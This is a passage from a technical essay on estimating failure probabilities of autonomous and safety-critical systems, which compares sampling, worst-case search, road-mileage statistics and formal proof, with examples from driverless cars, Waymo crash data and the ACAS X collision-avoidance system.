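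Repeated attempts can undermine even a fresh test. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe system 5 per cent of the time, and a company submits 20 unsafe versions one after another. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Reducing this to about 5 per cent would require a test that wrongly passes an unsafe system only 0.25 per cent of the time. If the test allows no failures, meeting that stricter limit takes twice as many runs.

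## How far can an estimated failure probability be trusted?

An estimate of p usually comes with an error bar that accounts only for random sampling error. P0 may also be wrong, the sampler may have missed a failure mode, or the simulator may not match real road conditions. Any of these can shift the estimate by far more than the error bar.

### A 10 per cent error in the noise

In the two-corner example, both disturbances have a standard deviation of one. Suppose the real figure is 1.1. Each disturbance then reaches 3 with probability Φ(−3/1.1), which is 0.00319 instead of 0.00135, and

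p = 2 × 0.00319² ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁵

This is 5.6 times the original 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the real figure is 0.9, p is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, about a tenth of the original. An engineer who knows the noise to within 10 per cent therefore knows p only to within a factor of 55.

The estimated failure probability is least reliable for the systems that are good enough to approve, because an error in the assumed noise changes the estimate more for safer systems. Of the two invented braking systems, system A fails when the noise reaches 3.72 standard deviations and system B when it reaches 6. If the standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than assumed, system A fails 3.6 times as often as estimated and system B 25 times as often.

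The shape of the distribution also affects p. Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution but has heavier tails. If both disturbances followed it, with the same mean and variance as before, p would be about seven times higher.

An engineer can learn P0 from data. If the noise is normal, about 190 independent measurements are enough to estimate its standard deviation to within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating p to within 10 per cent takes about 75,000 measurements, because a 1 per cent error in the standard deviation changes p by about 20 per cent. Collecting 75,000 measurements is realistic for many sensors, and about 100 of them would be above 3 standard deviations, so the engineer could also check the shape of the tail. For system B, only about one measurement in a billion would be above 6 standard deviations, so the engineer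 has to trust a formula in a region with no data.

### The highest p over a set of distributions

Engineers who can't settle on one P0 can state a set of plausible distributions and report the highest p that any of them gives. This is called *distributionally robust* estimation. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) treats the disturbance as an opponent who picks a distribution from the set at each step, while the controller must act without knowing which one. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) explains how to use such a game to find the starting states from which a system stays safe with at least a chosen probability, whichever distributions the opponent picks.

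The highest p depends on which distributions the set contains. If it contains only normal distributions with standard deviations between 0.9 and 1.1, the highest p in the two-corner example is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. A more cautious engineer might allow distributions of any shape within some Kullback–Leibler divergence of P0. To include the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1, the limit has to be about 0.019. The highest p in that larger set is 0.0033, roughly 900 times the original estimate. It comes from a distribution that makes every failure 900 times more likely and barely changes anything else. Looking for the highest p is therefore another worst-case search, over distributions instead of runs, and it has the same weakness of finding something that nobody expects to happen.

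*Model Calibration via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) shows how wide the resulting ranges can be. It addresses a challenge problem from NASA's Langley Research Center in which both the distribution and some fixed quantities are uncertain. The method simulates a set of draws, then reweights them, within limits set by the data, to make the failure probability as low or as high as possible. For the design under test, the probability of breaking at least one of three requirements could be anywhere from 0 to 0.82. The paper uses these ranges to guide later steps, which is reasonable, but they would not help an approval authority.

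A robust bound is therefore worth reporting when measurements justify a narrow set of distributions. Without such measurements, the bound mostly reflects uncertainty about P0.

### A missing corner

A sampler centred only on the right-hand corner almost always gives about half the true failure probability, because only about one draw in two billion would land in the other corner. The error bar does not show that anything is missing. After 1,800 runs, the 95 per cent interval is typically about 1.5 to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the true value of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

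An engineer can check for missed failure modes without any theory by drawing ordinary runs from P0. If N runs produce no new kind of failure, the missed modes have a combined probability below about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a missed mode as probable as the known one takes 1.6 million ordinary runs, about 900 times as many as the estimate itself took. That may be feasible with a fast simulator, but not when failures are much rarer.

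*Deep importance sampling* tries to find all the modes with fewer runs. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, describe these steps:

1. Run the simulator on a first batch of disturbances and label each run as safe or failed.
2. Train a neural network to predict the label from the disturbances.
3. Find the most likely point where the network predicts failure. Draw a flat boundary through it, set aside everything beyond the boundary, and find the most likely predicted failure in what remains. Repeat until no predicted failures remain.
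4. Draw new runs from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each of these points, and apply the importance sampling formula.

The points from step 3 are the dominating points described earlier. The network is built from straight-line pieces, so an optimiser can in principle find all of them. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* proves that if the list of these points is complete, the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows only moderately (polynomially) as failures become rarer.

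However, the list is complete only for the failures the network predicts, and the network may have learned the wrong failure region. A second version of the method replaces the estimate with an upper bound. It assumes that a failure remains a failure when the disturbances become more extreme, a property called *orthogonal monotonicity*. Under this assumption, a safe run at (2, 5) proves that every point in the rectangle between it and the origin is also safe. The method lowers the network's threshold until the predicted failures include every point that no run has proved safe, then estimates the probability of this larger region. On average, the result is at or above the true p.

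This is a clever way to turn safe runs into evidence, but it relies on a strong assumption. The definition covers only positive disturbances, so an engineer would have to treat the left and right halves of the two-corner example separately. The crosswalk example is harder to handle because a more extreme disturbance can be safer. A pedestrian who walks a little faster than usual may step in front of the car, while one who runs may be across before it arrives.

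Arief and colleagues tried the method on a driving program that faces one car cutting in ahead and another following closely behind. The crash probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The bound was 5.3 times too high, or about 2.5 times too high when the method collected its first batch in several rounds. For a traffic-sign classifier with random noise on every pixel, the corresponding bounds were 14 and 9.5 times too high.

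The traffic-sign test also shows that the conditions are hard to meet. The optimiser took 72 hours to find 100 dominating points, and Arief and colleagues stopped there although they thought the true number was much larger. The bounds were still conservative, but the proof of efficiency doesn't cover an incomplete set of points.

A bound 14 times too high can still support approval if the true failure probability p is far below the limit. It is less useful for choosing between two prototypes, because the gap between the bound and p may differ between them. None of these guarantees accounts for errors in P0 or the simulator.

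### Checking the simulator against the road

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a test of simulators called *Risk Estimation Fidelity*. A simulator passes if, at a chosen confidence level, its estimated failure rate is within a chosen tolerance of the rate estimated from road tests. The two estimates can differ because of sampling error in the simulation, sampling error in the road tests, and bias in the simulator. Running more tests reduces the sampling errors but not the bias, which can only be reduced by improving the simulator.

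Their invented example counts near misses as failures, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a required confidence of 95 per cent.

| Attempt | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Confidence that the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
| With more simulated runs | Same | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| With a better simulator | Same | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | 95% |

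The third attempt passes. Zhao and colleagues then run 50,000 simulated tests, find a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, and widen the interval by the tolerance on each side. They conclude with at least 90 per cent confidence that the real rate is between 0.7 and 5.0 per cent.

The 500 road tests alone give a 90 per cent interval of about 2.1 to 4.7 per cent, which is narrower on both sides. So in this example, the simulator adds nothing to the engineers' knowledge of the overall rate. Simulation could help only if the tolerance were much smaller than the uncertainty in the road data, and certifying such a small tolerance takes more road data.

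Rare failures make this harder still. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is too loose to be useful when p is one in a million, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more. Checking such a low rate directly would require real crashes, which engineers use simulation to avoid. In practice, they can compare only more common events, such as hard braking or near misses, and assume that a simulator that gets those right also gets crashes right. Even if the simulated and real failure rates match, the failures themselves may differ. Zhao and colleagues also want the test to be stricter about hazards that the simulator misses than about those that occur only in simulation.

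### Set scenarios or ordinary miles

The same paper compares two ways of choosing tests. *Mile-based testing* lets situations arise as they would in normal driving. *Scenario-based testing* divides driving into categories, such as cut-ins and crossings, and tests each one deliberately. Many engineers assume scenario-based testing is better at making cars safer because it concentrates on difficult cases.

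Zhao and colleagues assume that the car has a single fault and that engineers remove it completely once a test reveals it. If random driving triggers the fault with probability q per scenario, the expected failure rate after t random tests is q(1 − q)ᵗ. With scenario-based testing, the factor (1 − q)ᵗ becomes the probability that the tests in every category miss the fault.

Whether scenario-based or mile-based testing is more likely to find a fault depends on how common the affected category is in normal driving. Suppose there are 20 categories and 2,000 tests, and the fault appears in 2 per cent of runs in one category. Scenario-based testing runs 100 tests in each category, which gives an 87 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the affected category makes up 1 per cent of normal driving, mile-based testing covers it 20 times and has a 33 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the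 category makes up 30 per cent of driving, mile-based testing covers it 600 times and will almost certainly find the fault.

Finding more faults also does not necessarily reduce risk much, as with the lorry failures in the earlier repair example. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

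Engineers can also estimate the failure probability p from tests on a fixed set of scenarios. They multiply the failure rate in each category of scenario by how often that category occurs in driving, then add up the results. Those frequencies are part of P0, so an error in P0 also affects scenario-based estimates.

### The RAND calculation

Real roads supply real disturbances and need no simulator. The difficulty is the distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, start from the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treat each mile as an independent trial with failure probability F, so the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. As in the earlier calculation for aircraft software, 95 per cent confidence requires this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

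(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to show that their death rate is below a limit. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years with the same fleet. Showing that the rate of reported injuries is below 77 per 100 million miles requires only 3.9 million miles.

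The calculation also assumes that driving conditions stay the same. The Mobileye objection applies here too, because strictly speaking each software update would restart the count.

### Adding what engineers already believe

The RAND formula uses only the mileage as evidence. Nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe, and Strigini and others proposed conservative Bayesian inference to give those reasons some weight. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the RAND question.

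The engineers state a goal g for the death rate and their confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car meets it. They also need a limit b that they want to demonstrate. If there are no deaths, the least favourable belief that fits this confidence puts probability θ on a rate of exactly g and the rest on a rate just above b. After n miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives

odds that the rate is below b = θ/(1 − θ) × exp(n(b − g))

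Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. The human rate, b, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the goal, g, is 100 times lower.

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The middle row is close to RAND's figure, and strong evidence from before testing reduces that figure by three quarters. The method never supports a failure rate lower than g, however far the car drives, because the engineers gave no reason to believe in a lower rate.

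The approval authority can treat an estimate of p from simulation as one reason for its starting confidence, along with the design of the car's backup systems, without accepting the simulated failure rate as the real one. It can then raise or lower that confidence based on the car's record over miles driven on the road.

A software update or a move to another city reduces that confidence. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above. If the engineers are certain that a new version is no worse, they need no more miles. If they are 99 per cent sure, they need another 19 million, and if they are 80 per cent sure, they need about 170 million.

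A single death also increases the number of miles required. The method requires 3.9 billion miles to show a death rate below 0.41 per 100 million miles after one death, even with 90 per cent starting confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion.

### Popov's objection

Counting miles gives a mile on an empty motorway the same weight as a mile through crowded junctions in the rain. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that this makes both ordinary and conservative Bayesian methods unreliable. He proposes estimating the accident rate for each type of driving condition separately, as well as how often each type occurs.

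In an example Popov invented, his model becomes more pessimistic after cars drive 500 miles without an accident. Confidence that the accident rate is below 2 per 1,000 miles falls from 41 to 36 per cent under his model, but rises from 41 to 54 per cent under conservative Bayesian inference.

In Popov's model, the most dangerous of five conditions initially had an expected 10 per cent share of driving. The test cars spent about a quarter of their miles in that condition, which raised its expected share to 23 per cent. The estimated accident rate fell in every condition, but the shift towards more dangerous driving was enough to raise the expected overall rate, calculated from his figures, from about 2.3 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles.

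This result treats the test cars' routes as evidence of where customers will travel, which is questionable because the company chooses those routes. With the original mix of conditions, the same 500 miles would lower the expected rate to about 1.95. The example therefore shows that a mileage total is hard to interpret without knowing the driving conditions, not that accident-free driving is bad news in general. The opposite case is more worrying, because a company could collect millions of easy miles and appear to have proved far more than it has.

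Popov also finds that conservative Bayesian inference overreacts to accidents. With two accidents in the 500 miles, its confidence in the same limit falls to about 0.003 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in his own model. He admits that his model also makes strong assumptions, especially that experience in one condition provides no evidence about safety in another, but a camera fault that appears in rain on a motorway would probably appear in rain in a city too.

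### What the fleets show now

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the RAND distance, but that still doesn't settle their death rate. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. The Waymo car was probably not at fault, so whether the death counts again depends on how failure is defined. If it counts, making the same claim with 95 per cent confidence takes about 435 million miles. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and a difference between three and one could easily be luck.

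Serious injuries are common enough to give a clearer answer. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three instead of about 58. Even allowing for chance in a count of three, the reduction is at least 80 per cent if the human benchmark is right. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, a difference of 841 crashes.

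These are the company's own calculations, but independent research supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares Waymo cars with human drivers in four cities. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Chance alone makes a count of 64 uncertain by about a quarter, so the reduction could be between about 60 and 76 per cent. Deciding which crashes to include also involves judgement.

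The average reduction also differs widely between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the vehicles it covered. The differences between cities support Popov's main point, because a company that applied the Phoenix figure to Austin could be badly wrong.

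### What anyone could have known at approval

A system may have a good record after years of service even though nobody could have predicted it. Strigini makes this distinction in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Strigini was replying to Derek Jones, who had called RAND's 400-year figure silly and asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

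Strigini answers that such a fleet would already be in mass use, whereas RAND asked how to justify allowing mass use. He compares this with airliners. Accident statistics show that most large types turned out to be very safe, but the hard part of certification is judging whether a new type will be one of them or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

By 2020, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles in testing. Even if nobody had died, the RAND formula would have given only about 20 per cent confidence that their death rate was below that of human drivers. Test cars of that period also usually had a trained person ready to take over, which prevents some crashes and makes the driverless rate harder to judge.

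Less serious crashes are more frequent than fatal ones. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 20 million miles would include about 80 reportable crashes, so a large improvement would have been clear if the cars had been driving alone. An authority can therefore ask for a measured crash rate from a small fleet before it allows a large one, though it cannot reasonably ask for a measured death rate that early.

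The fleet records could also help test simulation. A company that had published a predicted crash rate for each city before launch could now compare it with the real one. Waymo and IIHS instead compare the fleet with human drivers, which is more urgent but doesn't show how accurate simulated estimates are.

### Claims that survive the errors

Some claims depend much less on P0 than others. The table shows how noise 10 per cent larger than the engineer assumed affects the earlier two-corner example and the redesigned system that tolerates disturbances up to 4 instead of 3.

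| Claim | With the assumed noise | With 10% more noise | Still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The redesigned system is safer | 1,800 times safer | 530 times safer | Yes |
| The two corners cause equally many failures | 50% each | 50% each | Yes |
| The original system fails less than once in 1,000 runs | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| The original system fails less than once in 100,000 runs | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | No |

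Comparing two versions of one system is usually the safest use of an estimated p. Both estimates share the same P0 and simulator, so many of the errors shift both in the same direction. The comparison is weaker if the versions fail for different reasons. Suppose one design fails when sensor noise exceeds 4 standard deviations, with a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and another fails when wind exceeds 4.2 standard deviations, with a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the wind is 10 per cent more variable than the engineer assumed, the second probability rises to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the ranking reverses. A version that developers tuned in the simulator may also be fitted to the simulator's quirks, and so perform better there than on the road.

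The wind example also applies to ranking the failure modes of one system. Large differences in estimated probability are believable, but small ones need better data on the disturbances involved. A missed mode doesn't change the order of the known ones, but it could rank above them all.

Evidence that a system is unsafe tends to be more reliable than evidence that it is safe. Estimates of frequent failures are less sensitive to small errors in P0, and engineers can try to reproduce the failures on a test track. Rocket 2 failed at about 24 times its maximum allowed rate, and would probably have exceeded that limit under any reasonable model of the wind. The simulator still has to represent the whole system, as the OpenPilot test without radar showed.

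An absolute failure rate close to a legal limit is the hardest claim to defend. A simulated p of half the limit is not enough, because a single missed mode or a few per cent of extra noise could push the true rate past the limit. A simulated p of a hundredth of the limit leaves more room for error. In the two-corner example, noise and a missing corner would together raise it by a factor of about 11, which would still keep it below the limit. That leaves only a factor of about nine for everything else the simulator gets wrong, and for events as rare as deaths, engineers can't measure that remaining error before the cars are in service.

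## When is looking for the worst case the better choice?

Worst-case search is a strong choice when someone is deliberately choosing the disturbances or when nobody can say how likely they are, because the failure probability p describes accidents and means little in either situation. It is also a strong choice when some failures do far more harm than others, when the rules allow no failures, and when a system still has many bugs.

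### Attackers

Someone who wants a system to fail will choose a disturbance that causes failure, even if it would rarely occur by accident. In the two-corner example, a person could cause a failure every time by setting both disturbances to 3, although random noise causes a failure only once in 274,000 runs. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) therefore recommends worst-case measures for security and probabilistic ones for safety and reliability.

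The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners is open to this kind of attack. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Pilots must obey at once, even if air traffic control has told them otherwise, but the radio messages have no authentication. In *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned in 2025 that an attacker could make fake aircraft appear on cockpit displays and possibly trigger these orders, though it considered this unlikely outside a laboratory.

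Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, argue that an attack using phantom aircraft has probably happened already. On 1 March 2025, the crews of eight aircraft approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington reported avoidance orders, and those who looked for the other aircraft saw nothing. The eight aircraft broadcast 110 automatic messages, and 106 of them put the intruder at exactly 2,300 feet. Longo and colleagues reproduced a matching attack with test equipment. According to a congressional committee, however, the FAA traced the interference to anti-drone equipment that the Secret Service was using nearby, so nobody has established that it was deliberate. Either way, a P0 learned from radar records of real traffic would have given a phantom aircraft a probability of about zero.

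People who favour sampling can answer that failure rates do carry some information about attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the relationship for a linear image classifier, which has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. If random noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate p, the nearest error is at distance

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

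where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is the first-order reliability method in reverse. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Most of the test images for real neural networks also came close to this prediction.

But the same formula also shows that a low failure rate gives little protection. Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in a billion only moves the nearest error from 0.23 away to 0.60 away. In an image of 150,000 numbers, random noise of this strength has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,000, or about 39. An attacker could therefore cause an error with a change about 65 times smaller than the random noise under which the classifier is almost always correct.

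Training on random samples has a similar limit. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes an earlier method that trained classifiers on randomly disturbed images, which made random failures rarer but left the classifiers with almost no resistance to worst-case attacks. Sampling is still suitable for unskilled attackers who only try random noise, a case that *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions. Engineers need to look for the worst case when the attacker is skilled.

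### No defensible P0

Engineers sometimes have no data on the disturbances and no agreed way to guess their distribution. Wang and colleagues use the distributionally robust approach described earlier to report the lowest probability, over a set of noise distributions, that an image classifier gives the right answer. They prove that if the set includes every distribution within a size limit, this probability equals the worst-case result.

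If at least one disturbance within the limit causes a failure, one of the distributions puts all its probability on that disturbance, and p is 1 under that distribution. If no disturbance causes a failure, p is 0 under every distribution. An engineer who knows nothing about P0 can therefore only ask whether a failure exists, which is what falsification and formal verification address.

Engineers usually know something, however, and may be able to show that a camera's noise does not depend on what is in view. Wang and colleagues prove that ruling out this dependence can raise the guaranteed probability of a right answer and never lowers it. In practice, they search over mixtures of normal distributions. This gives lower estimates than assuming a fixed distribution, as other researchers do, but doesn't cover every possible distribution.

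A worst-case search also needs an assumption about the disturbances, because someone has to set a limit on them. In the two-corner example, a limit of 2.9 would exclude every failure, while limits of 5 and 6 give different worst cases. An engineer who can't defend a P0 may find a limit just as hard to defend. The argument for worst-case search is strongest when the limit is physical, such as the maximum force of a motor.

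### Rare failures with many victims

A count of failures treats a bruise and a disaster alike. Suppose a driverless bus has two kinds of failure, with harm measured in deaths and a slight injury counted as a thousandth of a death:

| Invented failure | Failures per million trips | Harm per failure | Expected harm per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking injures a passenger slightly | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
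| Bus stops on a level crossing and a train hits it | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |

Level-crossing collisions account for only one in 10,000 failures but five sixths of the expected harm. A thousand samples from p* would have a 90 per cent chance of including none of these collisions, whereas a search for the most harmful run would target them directly.

Sampling can take severity into account with a small change. Let h(x) be the harm in run x, and H the expected harm, which is the average of h over P0. The engineer then samples from

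P0(x) × h(x) / H

This distribution is the ideal proposal for estimating the expected harm H, just as p* is for estimating p, because every run drawn from it contributes exactly H to the estimate. In the bus example, five samples in six would be level-crossing collisions.

An approval authority may also care more about disasters than an average does. *Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance that Zhao lists among the alternatives to a plain probability, is the average harm in the worst share α of runs. For the bus, it takes these values:

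| Share of trips included (α) | Conditional value at risk |
|---|---|
| All trips | 0.0000006 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 |
| Worst 1 in a million | 0.5 |
| Worst 1 in 100 million | 50 |

The measure moves from the average to the worst case as α shrinks, so the authority can choose a point between the two. A simple cut-off is less informative because it can miss rare, severe failures. The harm that the bus exceeds on no more than one trip in a million is 0.001, which does not reflect the level-crossing failure.

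These calculations depend on the estimate of 0.01 collisions per million trips, the number engineers would know least well. If the true rate were ten times lower, the level-crossing failure would cause a third of the expected harm instead of five sixths. A search that ranks runs by harm can find this failure without an estimate of its frequency, and the bus company might then avoid level crossings. Searching by severity is therefore worthwhile even if the final decision depends on expected harm.

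Tail measures also cannot replace worst-case methods when a system faces an attacker. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, classifiers trained to minimise conditional value at risk, or a related measure, had difficulty matching the usual level of resistance to worst-case attacks.

### Requirements without exceptions

The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applies however improbable the failure is, so one counterexample shows that a design breaks the rule. The same is true of any *safety property*, which is Corso and colleagues' term for a requirement that a certain bad event must never happen.

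Engineers need a proof to show that a system meets such a requirement. A search that finds no failure is not enough, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) explains for attacks on image classifiers.

Sampling can also refute an absolute requirement, since every draw from p* is a counterexample. But finding one this way may take more computation, as it did for the commercial truck.

Absolute requirements are more realistic for parts of a system than for the whole. Designers can reasonably demand that software never orders two aircraft to climb into each other's path, but not that the aircraft never come dangerously close, because sensors are noisy and pilots take time to react. A system that gave orders early enough to prevent every close encounter would also give far too many unnecessary orders.

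### Early bugs and the ACAS X study

Early in development, any bug is worth finding, and the next revision would make a precise estimate of the failure probability p out of date. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, used adaptive stress testing on the part of an unfinished commercial flight management system that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. The search favoured failures that were both severe and likely, and it found faults such as kinks and disconnected segments in the predicted path. Moss wanted to report such faults before deployment, including those that tests against written requirements would miss.

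The best-documented use of this approach is on ACAS X, the system that the FAA developed to replace TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes during development. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, as defined by the 500-foot and 100-foot rule from the first section. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no orders from ACAS X. The pilots always obeyed orders, but took five seconds to react to the first and three seconds for later ones. The simulated sensors had no noise.

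Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and looked for encounters in which only one of them failed.

| What the search looked for | Starting situations | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X failures with two aircraft | 100 | In 18 situations |
| ACAS X failures with three aircraft | 100 | In 25 situations |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 situations |
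| TCAS fails but ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 situations |

Given the same computing time, naive Monte Carlo found no near collisions in the two-aircraft situations. Starting from many different situations also helped the search avoid returning the same failure repeatedly.

In several two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had given an order but before the pilot reacted. The pilot then began to climb towards the other aircraft from below. The most important three-aircraft failure came from the way the aircraft coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs to settle which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In the failures the search found, all three received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way.

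Lee and colleagues reported their results to the developers of ACAS X, and the results became part of the system's certification case. The standards body RTCA accepted the system in September 2018. By January 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, regulators in the United States and Europe had allowed airlines to use it.

This is good evidence that single failures can help engineers, but the developers already knew about the coordination flaw, so the search only confirmed its importance. The search also looked for *likely* failures under a model of real air traffic, so its success does not support a worst-case search that ignores P0. Even with that model, Lee and colleagues considered many of the failures very unlikely in real flight.

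In one such failure, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just before passing it. ACAS X could guard against this by giving orders earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary orders in ordinary flight. Lee and colleagues point out that a designer has to weigh the probabilities of the different situations to decide whether to make this change.

From simulations of about six million typical encounters, the developers estimated the probability of a near collision at 2.18 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.74 in 10,000 with ACAS X, a reduction of 20 per cent. ACAS X also gave about half as many alerts in another set of encounters. The search results agree with this ranking, but the counts of 39 failures against 28 don't measure how much safer ACAS X is, because the search did not draw encounters in proportion to their frequency.

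### Testing for bugs or testing for use

In the 1990s, software engineers had a similar argument about debug testing and operational testing. Debug testers choose the inputs they think are most likely to cause failures, while operational testers draw inputs as they would occur in use, as in naive Monte Carlo. Supporters of a development method called Cleanroom largely gave up debug testing, and one critic said this led to false confidence.

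Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared the two by asking how often a program would fail after testers had repaired every failure they found. They divided the program's failures into groups, each of which disappears with a single repair. Let qᵢ be the probability that an input in ordinary use triggers group i, and dᵢ the probability that a debug test does. After T tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure probability is

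- Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ with operational testing
- Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ with debug testing.

Each term is a group's failure rate multiplied by the chance that every test misses that group. The formulas assume that each repair removes the whole group and causes no new failures.

In one worked case, a program has 20 groups of failures, each in a different part of its input range. One group is large, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the other 19 are small, with a rate of 1 in 10,000 each. The debug tester divides the tests equally among the 20 parts. A test in the large group's part finds it 5 per cent of the time, but a test in a small group's part finds it once in 100,000 attempts. The table gives the expected number of failures per 10,000 runs after repairs.

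| Tests | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 400 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| 1,318 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 7 |

Debug testing leaves the better program after 400 tests because it finds the large group faster. After that, it finds almost nothing more, since the tester's intuition about the small groups is poor. Operational testing keeps finding them and overtakes debug testing after about 1,318 tests. By 10,000 tests, it has removed about 12 of the 19 small groups on average.

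Frankl and colleagues admit that this early advantage for debug testing is small and that they had to choose the numbers carefully to get it. A debug tester with better intuition would do much better. The paper also describes a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers find and repair one bug after another but hardly improve the program, because those bugs almost never matter in use.

Operational testing is unlikely to find very rare failures. If the failure probability p is one in a million, 10,000 operational tests will almost certainly find nothing to repair, so only debug testing might improve the program. But debug testing can't measure how reliable the program has become.

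Sampling from p* finds failures in the same proportions as operational testing, without the safe runs in between. In the worked case, 29 perfect samples from p* would, on average, leave about the same failure probability as 10,000 operational tests. Real samplers need many runs before they come close to p*, so an engineer would gain nothing by using one on this program. A sampler becomes useful when p is so small that operational testing would take millions of runs.

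Frankl and colleagues treated all failures as equally serious, but noted that engineers could apply the same analysis to each level of severity separately. They also found that with failure groups of three sizes, the better method can change from debug testing to operational testing and back, which is a reason to use both. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, later studied the same problem of how to test a program to make it more reliable in use.

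### Combining search, sampling and proof

Lee and colleagues searched for likely failures of ACAS X, its risk was measured in simulations of millions of encounters, and other researchers applied formal verification to it. According to Lee and colleagues, formal proofs often cover only simplified models or parts of a system.

Engineers can also connect the methods so that each makes the next one easier:

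1. Search from many starting points, ranking some runs by likelihood and others by harm.
2. Use the failures found as starting points for Markov chains, or as the centres of a proposal for importance sampling. Draw some runs from P0 as well, in case the search missed a failure mode.
3. Estimate p and the expected harm from new runs. If a new kind of failure appears, add it to the proposal and sample again.
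4. Prove what is small enough to prove, such as the rules by which two aircraft decide who climbs.

A proof can also reduce the sampling that remains. Suppose engineers have proved that no failure occurs for any disturbance in a set A. Then

p = P(X is outside A) × P(failure, given that X is outside A)

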